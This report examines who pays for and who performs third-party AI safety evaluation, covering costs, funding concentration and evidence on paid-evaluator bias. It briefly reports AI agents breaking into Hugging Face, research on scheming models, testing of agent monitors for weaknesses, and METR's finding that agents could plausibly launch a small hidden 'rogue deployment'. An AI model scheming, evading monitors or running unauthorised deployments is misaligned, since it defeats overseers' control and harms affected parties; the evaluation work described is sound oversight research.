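# Public and private funding and delivery of third-party AI safety evaluation

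## What is third-party AI safety evaluation, and why separate who pays from who does it?

Third-party AI safety evaluation is the testing of an AI company's systems and safety practices by people who do not work for that company. The testers include state bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), commercial firms, and nonprofits such as METR, which is best known for measuring how far AI models can work on their own. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, put the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide.

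In late September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers did not expect, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document promising, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The promise is voluntary. Whoever does the work will need money, access to the models and permission to publish, and different parties can provide these.

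### Evaluations, system cards and audits

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Typically the tester gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. An evaluation might measure how well the model can hack, or check whether it lies. The results can change what a developer does next. For example, if a model is very good at hacking, the developer may train it to refuse hacking requests from the general public.

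Outsiders mostly learn the results of third-party evaluations from a system card, the report that a developer writes and publishes with a new model to describe the model's properties and risks. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, OpenAI wrote that the British and American institutes, METR and two other private evaluators had tested its models, and that it reports their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". However, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that system cards often mention outside testers only in general terms, and that Google DeepMind frequently refers to such testing without naming the testers.

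Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An audit therefore needs a claim or a standard to check against, and it ends in a conclusion that people who never saw the evidence can rely on, whereas an evaluation can end in just a number. An auditor may well use evaluations as evidence, much as a financial auditor counts the stock in a warehouse before giving an opinion on the accounts.

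In March 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, reported on its tests of early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some readers mistook the work for an audit. In a statement dated 30 May 2024 in LessWrong's *METR (org)*, an index of forum posts about the organisation, METR said it had audited neither model and described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or duty to share its findings outside the two companies, and nobody had formally committed to considering those findings before release. Its access was also too limited for an audit. According to OpenAI's system card, the testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a particular task) and never had the version that went on sale.

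METR's later work has come closer to an audit. It reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. In January 2026, they also said that auditing of frontier developers, in the full sense they define, did not yet exist.

### Who benefits from outside testing

Outside testing can serve several purposes even when it falls short of an audit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, distinguishes three, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

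Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Suppose a developer reports, based on its own tests, that its model falls just short of a dangerous level of skill at autonomous AI research. An outsider might rerun the tests, examine whether they measure the right skill, or check the reasoning from the scores to the claim that the model is safe to release.

Outside evaluators bring different methods to robustness testing. METR has its own suites of tasks, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model covertly works against the people in charge of it. Robustness testing also includes adversarial testing, in which experts try to get past a model's safeguards as a criminal would.

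Supplementation is closer to hiring a consultant. A developer without enough biologists might ask biosecurity specialists to design a test for its internal use.

These functions benefit different parties, though the Forum does not draw that conclusion. Supplementation serves the developer, which gets expertise without keeping specialists on staff and so has a clear reason to pay. Confirmation and robustness testing matter most to people who have reason to doubt the developer's word: customers, insurers, governments, and anyone the model could harm. Most of them have no practical way to buy a test.

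### Why the market supplies too little

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who did not pay. A flood siren, for example, warns the whole valley, no matter who bought it. A published finding that a model can help attackers break into hospital networks works in much the same way. Once the developer fixes the fault, hospitals that never used the model are safer, and rival developers know what to look for.

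Suppose a test costs $1 million. It is worth $400,000 to the developer, in accidents avoided and customers won, and $20 to each of 100,000 other people, or $2 million in all. The total benefit of $2.4 million is well above the cost, but the developer would lose $600,000 by paying for the test, and no single outsider would pay $1 million for a $20 benefit. More generally, if a test costs *c* and is worth *b* to the developer and *B* to everyone else, it is worth doing when *b* + *B* is greater than *c*. A developer that considers only its own interest will buy the test only when *b* is greater than *c*. Tests whose cost falls between *b* and *b* + *B* therefore go undone unless someone else pays.

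Developers get enough of the benefit themselves that some volunteer for testing. According to Brundage and colleagues, it helps them catch faults before they become expensive, earn the trust of business customers and public agencies, and gather evidence for use in court. But much of the benefit to others depends on publication. If a developer keeps a result secret, it can still repair its model, but customers cannot use the result to compare products and other developers cannot learn from it.

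Buyers also cannot easily tell good testing from bad. This makes testing a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner can see that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Similarly, when a model passes its tests and then causes no visible harm, the buyer may still not know whether the tests were thorough or weak.

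Technical details make this worse. A model's score depends partly on the harness, the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations warns that a standard harness can understate a model's capabilities, and cites GPT-5.5, whose measured performance in simulated hacking exercises changed materially with the harness. Brundage and colleagues add that the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. A customer who reads that testers found no dangerous capability would have to repeat much of the work to know how reassuring that result is.

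When buyers cannot judge quality, careful sellers struggle to charge for it. Economists call the result adverse selection. Brundage and colleagues expect it among AI developers too, because responsible developers spend more on safety while less cautious rivals spend less and make similar claims.

The main reason to separate payment from delivery is that more money, whoever provides it, eases the shortage of testing but does not make a test credible. To judge that, readers need to know who chose the tester, what the tester had access to, and whether bad results would have been reported to readers.

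### Five decisions

Anyone arranging outside testing has to settle who pays, who does the testing, who appoints the evaluator, who grants access to the model and the company's records, and who decides what the public can read. People often conflate these questions, as though an evaluator that takes no fee must be independent in every other respect.

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that an evaluator can take no fee from a developer and still depend on it. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers have provided it with access and tokens (the units used to meter model use). METR's staff did the work under a partnership with OpenAI, and no government or fund appointed them. OpenAI decided what the testers could access, which included the final model, a "railfree" version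 and the model's raw chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer). METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its write-up that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before publication.

At the opposite extreme, METR lists its reports on the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having had no company involvement, so the developer had no say over the testing or the text. The drawback is that METR does this kind of work only after release, when a warning can no longer delay or prevent the release.

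Publicly funded evaluators also depend on developers for access. The British government pays for AISI, and AISI's own staff do its testing, but developers take part voluntarily and decide how much to show before release. Evaluators also need enough time with a model. NPR reported that OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

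The choice of who appoints the evaluator is perhaps the most overlooked decision. A developer that picks its own evaluator can shop around for a lenient one, even if the fee is modest. If the developer instead paid a fixed charge to a separate body that appointed the evaluator, it could bear the whole cost and have no say in who was chosen.

Evaluators have begun to negotiate these points separately. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter, with more than 100 signatories, about evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. The signatories ask for four things, any of which a developer could grant while refusing the rest: no payment that depends on the findings, funding that continues even if the findings are unwelcome, access equal to that of highly privileged employees, and the right to publish, subject only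 to time-limited redactions for reasons such as security and privacy.

### Payers and providers

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended a task force to research how to conduct and fund third-party audits. It also described one possible answer, a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the safety outcomes it wants and then creates or supports private bodies that compete to provide the detailed oversight. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) noted that auditing can combine government and private actors under a range of funding models. The Frontier Model Forum says the field still lacks clear economic models.

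The grid below pairs each possible payer with each kind of provider. The proposals in its last two rows come from Brundage and colleagues, who describe them in a few lines and recommend none, because there is little evidence on how they would work.

| Who pays | Public body delivers | Commercial firm delivers | Nonprofit delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Real: UK AISI tests models before release | Proposed: a "regulatory market" of private firms with government support | – |
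| Developer | – | Real: security auditors check developers' data protection (SOC 2 reports) | Real, in kind: free tokens for METR |
| Philanthropy | – | – | Real: donations to METR |
| Pooled fund | – | Proposed: a pool run by a regulator pays auditors | Proposed: an industry levy, held by an independent body, pays auditors |
| Insurer or customer | – | Proposed: insurers pay auditors | Proposed: business customers in high-stakes sectors pay auditors |

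A pairing marked with a dash may still be possible. The choice of column matters little in the last two rows, because Brundage and colleagues have both for-profit and nonprofit auditors in mind and any of the four proposals could fund either kind. The rows matter more, since they show that every working arrangement in the grid is funded by government, developers or donors.

METR appears twice because donors fund it while developers supply some of what it needs to do its work. Mixed support is normal for assessment organisations, which Brundage and colleagues describe as relying on both philanthropy and company payments.

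Two arrangements in the same cell of the grid can also differ greatly, in ways that matter to a reader deciding how far to trust the result. A developer might pay a commercial firm that it chose itself and edit the report before release, or it might pay a firm that holds a government licence and must report to a regulator.

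## Who tests frontier models today, what does it cost, and who pays?

Developers run most of the tests they describe in their system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping study, matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal and about 166 were run by outsiders, or slightly more than two per card.

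The same outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some of them take money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Brundage and colleagues describe the field as a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. Larger companies do some of this work too. CNBC (2026) counts Accenture among the evaluators, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients.

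The 68% figure misses outside tests that no card cites, probably including METR's tests of DeepSeek's models, which METR ran without the company. It also gives a one-day check the same weight as a month of testing.

The balance between developers and outside evaluators also varies by subject, and developers may do most of the testing reported in system cards while leaving whole subjects to others. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources for evaluations of matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. It found that the developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial and, in some areas, declining.

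### How concentrated the funding is

The mapping study found that the same few philanthropic, corporate and government funders repeatedly support the outside evaluators. It also found that funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Some concentration is expected even if funding is random. If 20 evaluations were each assigned a funder at random from a list of ten, the average funder would support two, but the busiest would typically support four or five. Only a bigger imbalance would suggest a cause other than chance.

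This standard is fairly easy to meet, because nobody funds AI evaluators at random. Funding could be just as concentrated without any coordination, since a few foundations care about the subject and most do not. Concentration also does not prove that a funder influenced a finding.

The study could map only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. The field could depend less on a few sources than it seems to if the undisclosed money comes from donors who appear nowhere else, or more if it comes from the familiar donors through intermediaries. For example, METR lists the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden among its supporters, but not the donors to those funds. The study recommends greater transparency, a wider base of funders and stronger institutions to connect funders with evaluators.

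### Evaluators that live on donations

METR's income has grown quickly. In October 2024, METR announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that a group of philanthropists would give about $38 million to a joint project with the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR asked donors for around $15 million for 2026, split equally among its three main lines of work. In August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

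CNBC compares the $71 million in commitments with METR's total contributions for 2024, which were $13.6 million according to its tax filing. Donors may pay their commitments over several years, so METR's annual budget has probably grown by less than the comparison suggests. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the $71 million to get an annual rate of $142 million, which would be right only if METR raised the same amount again in the following six months.

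METR receives both philanthropic and government money. It lists as funders foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* adds that it cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies.

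The main argument for donor funding is that a donor, unlike a developer, does not lose sales when a report is unfavorable. Donors can also pay for work that no single developer has much reason to buy. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one such project, the *Frontier Risk Report*, for which METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether AI agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. A developer might well pay for an assessment of its own agents, but it would gain little from paying to assess its rivals' agents too.

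The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 after leading policy research at OpenAI, has a similar policy. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts computing credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Transluce, which researches how AI systems behave, is a nonprofit, like SecureBio.

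### Evaluators that charge

By contrast, Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. It argues that evaluators should earn a proper living from their work, as they would in an established industry, at least until the field is ready for other ways of paying them.

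Apollo tries to control the resulting conflict of interest with four rules. It refuses any job where the pay depends on the outcome. It accepts evaluation contracts, but no grants or investments, from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in that company's evaluation. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

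In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the nonprofit that had housed it, to become a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter). It expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round, while philanthropy continues to support its governance and some of its research. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders, and it plans to add a second such seat when the board grows to six seats.

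The change gave Apollo a new source of income. It is building software to monitor AI coding agents, and its first target customers are companies at the frontier of developing or using them. A developer could therefore buy Apollo's software while also having its models evaluated by Apollo. Apollo's four rules predate the change and do not mention product sales. If a developer paid Apollo far more for software than for evaluations, Apollo would have a reason to keep that developer happy, even though no payment depended on what an evaluation found.

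Vals AI is a for-profit startup that builds benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to measure how well models do the work of particular industries. Its chief executive told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026. In August it announced a $40 million funding round, almost three times what METR received in contributions in 2024.

Investors seem more willing to back tests that help customers choose a product than tests that mostly protect other people, as the public-good argument would predict. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance. They omit, for instance, how often a model introduces security holes into the software it writes.

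Some developers also pay consultants to test their models. Anthropic is funding Accenture's embedded evaluators directly, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

### What the work costs

Published cost figures from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of the work rather than whole evaluations. Staff are a large expense because evaluators hire from the same pool as developers, and METR's *Careers* page lists base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs. The time needed varies a lot. One METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic in early 2026 testing the systems that monitor its AI agents for weaknesses, and in October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, three outside investigators spent six days on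 OpenAI's premises. According to MINT Research, they worked through roughly 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated.

More money does not immediately increase the number of researchers who can do this work. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money she had raised.

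Evaluators also have to pay human experts to do the test tasks. To claim that a model can do a job that takes a person eight hours, METR has to time people doing that job. These human baselines get more expensive as models improve and can do longer tasks. Suppose experts charge $100 an hour and three of them attempt each of the many tasks a useful test needs. An eight-hour task would cost $2,400 in fees, and a task that takes a month of full-time work, or about 160 hours, would cost $48,000.

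In late 2025, METR said that most of the tasks used for its original measurements took human contractors eight hours or less, that frontier models could already complete many of them, and that it was building longer ones. METR was also repeating its study of whether AI tools speed up programmers, this time with around 40 developers instead of 16.

Some tests need expensive materials. A client asked EquiStamp, a commercial evaluator, for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that to do this responsibly his company would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. It would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments, and a benchmark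 with 20 zero-days would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it.

Computing is another cost, and a test in which a model works for hours uses far more computing power than a list of questions. One indication of scale comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress and built the FrontierMath benchmark. Its *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant received in July 2026 specifically for its compute budget.

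Handling secrets also adds to evaluators' costs. METR reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credits, and that in May attackers probed its systems for internal data. METR increased its security spending as a result.

Legal work can also cost more than the technology. In August 2026, AVERI tested one of Google's smaller Gemini models inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that hid the test questions from Google and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from AVERI. According to MINT Research, the project's technical report put the extra computing at under 5% and identified the main expense as legal agreements, code review and the coordination they required.

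Free access and tokens give the evaluator a model to test and reduce the computing bill, but the evaluator still needs money for salaries, human baselines, zero-days and security. The access can also be too limited. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to a model with other testers, that a usage cap stops them from running large tests, and that they sometimes get days to test a model where they once had weeks.

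METR calls the free tokens it receives from developers "significant" but gives no dollar value, so readers cannot judge how much of its work the tokens support.

### Grants from developers

A developer can also pay for the creation of a test without hiring anyone to assess its model. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* describes four approaches to developing evaluations: government-led development, government collaboration with contractors, grants to third parties, and development by AI companies themselves. Anthropic's 2024 call for third-party evaluations and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund are developer-backed grant schemes.

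Grants can fund new tests for everyone to use, and the people who write them need not depend on the developer for their next contract. But the funder has a large say in what the tests cover. A developer that gives grants could skew that coverage, without anyone altering a result, by funding tests only for the risks it is ready to discuss.

Grants from AI companies also don't reach some of the most experienced evaluators. METR takes no money from AI companies, and Apollo's rules bar it from accepting separate grants from any developer it evaluates. The grant schemes are therefore likely to suit academics and newer groups better.

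### The dispute over donors

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropic support is too small for a field that has to grow, and unpredictable. Redwood Research's revenue, for example, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in an anonymous newsletter that cites Redwood's tax filings. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, drawing on its reserves. The fall may overstate the trouble, because a multi-year grant can appear in a single year's accounts. Even so, an evaluator that wants to hire people for five years would struggle to plan around such uneven income.

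A more serious worry is that evaluators swap dependence on developers for dependence on a few like-minded donors. The biggest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that it has directed 30 to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research, or about $336 million since 2017. That estimate is shaky because the article later gives the same figure as Coefficient Giving's total for all causes since 2011. Individual grants are easier to check, and Epoch AI lists five from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and 2026, totaling about $34.6 million.

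Donors can shape the field without asking for a favourable report. If most of them worry about AI escaping human control, groups that study loss of control will grow, and groups with other concerns will find it harder to start. The field could then neglect certain questions even if every evaluation were honest. Coefficient Giving seems to accept part of this criticism, having published a post titled "AI safety and security need more funders".

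Curi reported that in September 2026 some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. Critics also pointed to ties with effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good through charity and careers. Many AI safety donors belong to it. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR.

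METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a lab are well placed to test its models. This is a reasonable defence of hiring them but a weaker answer to the worry about personal ties, for which the usual remedy is to disclose the tie or keep the person off the evaluation.

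Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, made the most specific accusation. He claimed that Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund Coefficient Giving and a related foundation, Good Ventures, and that because both support METR, Anthropic's evaluator depends on Anthropic's success. Protos reported the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz said that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient Giving.

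The link to METR looks like the weakest part of Bass's claim. METR's published list of supporters names neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, but the list is incomplete, and their money could have reached METR indirectly through the pooled funds it includes. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which is critical of the field's funding, says METR deliberately moved away from this source of funding after its predecessor received about $1.5 million from it in 2022.

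A better-documented link is through Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended some of the donations METR has received. METR's rule against taking money from frontier companies' employees, as stated on its donation page, does not mention investors. An investor can gain more from a favourable report than an ordinary employee can, so extending the rule to large shareholders would close a gap.

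Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety practices, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. SaferAI has ranked Anthropic first but has also lowered its score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Tallinn's investment in Anthropic evidently did not stop SaferAI from criticising the company, though nobody knows what score a rater with other funders would have given.

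Finding more donors would reduce these problems, and METR has tried to do this by gathering many supporters. But evaluators would still need access to companies' models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies open their private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

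## Does it bias the findings when the tested company pays the evaluator?

Evidence from other industries suggests that payment by the tested company often biases the findings, especially when the company also chooses the evaluator and nobody re-checks the work. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in India and from credit ratings, and it applies only partly to AI. Nobody appears to have run a comparable study of AI evaluators, so the size of the effect in AI is unknown.

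### How leniency can pay

An evaluator hired by a developer to test a new model has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. If the evaluator finds a serious problem, the developer would prefer a mild report and can hire someone else next time. The evaluator wants that next job, and customers who read the report cannot easily tell whether the testing was thorough.

Let *r_f* be the chance that the developer renews the relationship after a favourable report, and *r_a* the chance after an adverse one. *V* is the value of the continuing relationship to the evaluator, *d* is the chance that someone exposes the leniency, and *L* is what the evaluator loses if that happens. Leniency pays when

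(*r_f* − *r_a*) · *V* > *d* · *L*

The left side is the future business the evaluator expects to gain by being lenient, and the right side is the expected cost of getting caught.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer renews its evaluator's contract 90% of the time after a favourable report and 50% after an adverse one. Renewal is worth $10 million to the evaluator. Leniency has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the evaluator $40 million. The expected gain from leniency is 0.4 × $10 million, or $4 million, and the expected loss is 0.05 × $40 million, or $2 million. A purely self-interested evaluator would therefore be lenient, even though exposure would cost it four times what renewal is worth.

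The fee for the current job does not appear in the formula. A rule against pay that depends on the findings, such as Apollo's, is worth having, but it does not remove this incentive. Brundage and colleagues also point out that an auditor on a flat fee may still think that future work, or continued access, depends on favourable findings. For an evaluator like METR, which takes no fee, *V* is the value of that access.

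If a government or a fund appoints the evaluator and ignores how favourable its past reports were, *r_f* equals *r_a*, the gain from leniency is zero, and even a small risk of exposure is enough to deter it. This holds even if the developer still pays for the evaluation. Re-testing deters leniency by raising the expected loss. If a second team repeated some of the tests and raised the chance of exposure from 5% to 15%, the expected loss would rise to $6 million, more than the gain from leniency.

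The formula leaves out the cost of the work. An evaluator with a guaranteed next job might still skimp on testing to save money, so outside appointment works best when the fee covers a proper test and someone checks that the test took place.

Bias can also arise without dishonesty. If evaluators differ in how rigorously they test models, and the developer picks the least rigorous one, the published findings will be too reassuring even if that evaluator accurately reports what it found.

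### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the system that began in 1996, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, carried out with the regulator.

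The old rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about $800. Factories that reported paying for an audit paid about $480 on average, so at least some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

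The study covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but got no warning of the visits.
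- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got about $700 per audit and the most accurate half got about $1,050.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at factories under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand that they might. For particulates from boilers, auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, while the re-checks found 59% above it. Auditors also reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

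The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but 39% of auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

The new system seems to have led largely the same auditors to report more honestly, rather than simply attracting more honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new one. This is also some evidence against the pessimistic view, which Duflo and colleagues trace to earlier work by Bazerman and others, that auditors who are closely involved with their clients cannot be impartial whatever the incentives.

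Factories responded to the more accurate reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. The reduction was mostly in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and so was the change in the share of readings within the legal limit. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

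### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show the effect of any one reform. In particular, it does not show what would have happened if the central pool had paid the auditors but the factories had still chosen them. It also does not separate the effect of who paid the auditors from the effect of how much they were paid, which was nearly double the usual price.

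Reported pollution at factories under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. This comparison is weaker than the main results because every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so another change at that time could explain the rise.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still attract clients even if there were re-checks. The old limit of three years per factory may have achieved so little because a lenient auditor who lost one client to it could use the same reputation to win another.

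Gujarat later adopted a version of the system across the state. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software has assigned auditors to factories at random since March 2015, but the factories still pay a fixed cost for the audit. J-PAL, the research network behind the study, reports results for the experiment but not for the statewide system, so it is unclear how well random assignment works when the industry pays.

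For AI, the experiment is good evidence that evaluators respond to incentives, but poor evidence of how large the bias would be. A Gujarati auditor could invent a pollution reading for a fraction of the cost of taking one. AI evaluators probably seldom fabricate results, but they can be lenient in subtler ways, such as testing fewer risks, spending less time trying to draw out a dangerous ability, or describing a worrying result in mild language. A 20% re-check would catch an invented pollution reading but could easily miss mild wording.

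Re-checking results is also harder in AI than in emissions testing. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, which they can compare with a legal limit. AI scores vary with the test harness, and there is no agreed limit for which scores are unacceptable.

Random assignment requires a pool of interchangeable evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the study's first year, but only a few organisations can seriously test an AI model's skill in a field such as biology. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, and this approach seems likely to suit evaluators who work inside a developer.

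The effect on pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce in AI evaluation. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, while a bad result in a voluntary evaluation carries no comparable penalty. More honest reports might therefore do less to change how AI developers behave than they did to reduce factories' pollution.

### Who pays for credit ratings

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Rating agencies once charged the investors who used the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the issuers (the companies whose bonds it rated), and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974.

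*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap as a natural experiment, comparing Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring it higher fees.

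Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, even though this looks like a clear case of bias. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that a contract with the issuer should give the agency more private information about the issuer's finances. If S&P's ratings had been too low because it lacked information, learning more could have made them both higher and more accurate. Bonsall found that agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors.

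Both findings can be true, because an agency could learn more about every issuer while still favouring the most lucrative ones. Determining whether a particular set of high ratings is inflated requires checking how the borrowers fared afterwards.

Baghai and Becker's *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* studies credit rating agencies in India. Rating agencies often sell other services to the companies they rate, and from 2010 Indian regulators made them disclose those relationships. Companies that bought other services from an agency got higher ratings from it than from agencies that sold them no such services, yet they defaulted more often. Both effects grew with the amount paid. The agencies' better knowledge of their clients cannot easily explain this pattern, because it should have led them to give the riskier ones lower ratings.

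The same conflict could arise if Apollo sells its monitoring software to developers whose models it evaluates.

Complexity seems to make the problem worse. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, studied securities backed by mortgages and other loans. After controlling for many measures of credit risk, they found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. The bias was larger for very complex deals and for deals made during the credit boom. This is a concern for AI evaluation because a frontier model is at least as hard for an outsider to judge as a mortgage security, and AI is booming in 2026.

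Changing who pays may only change the direction of the bias. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds that paid more interest. Some investors must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so they benefit when a high-return bond also has a high rating. Having customers pay for AI evaluations could create a similar bias, because a customer who has already built a product on a model might not welcome a bad report about it.

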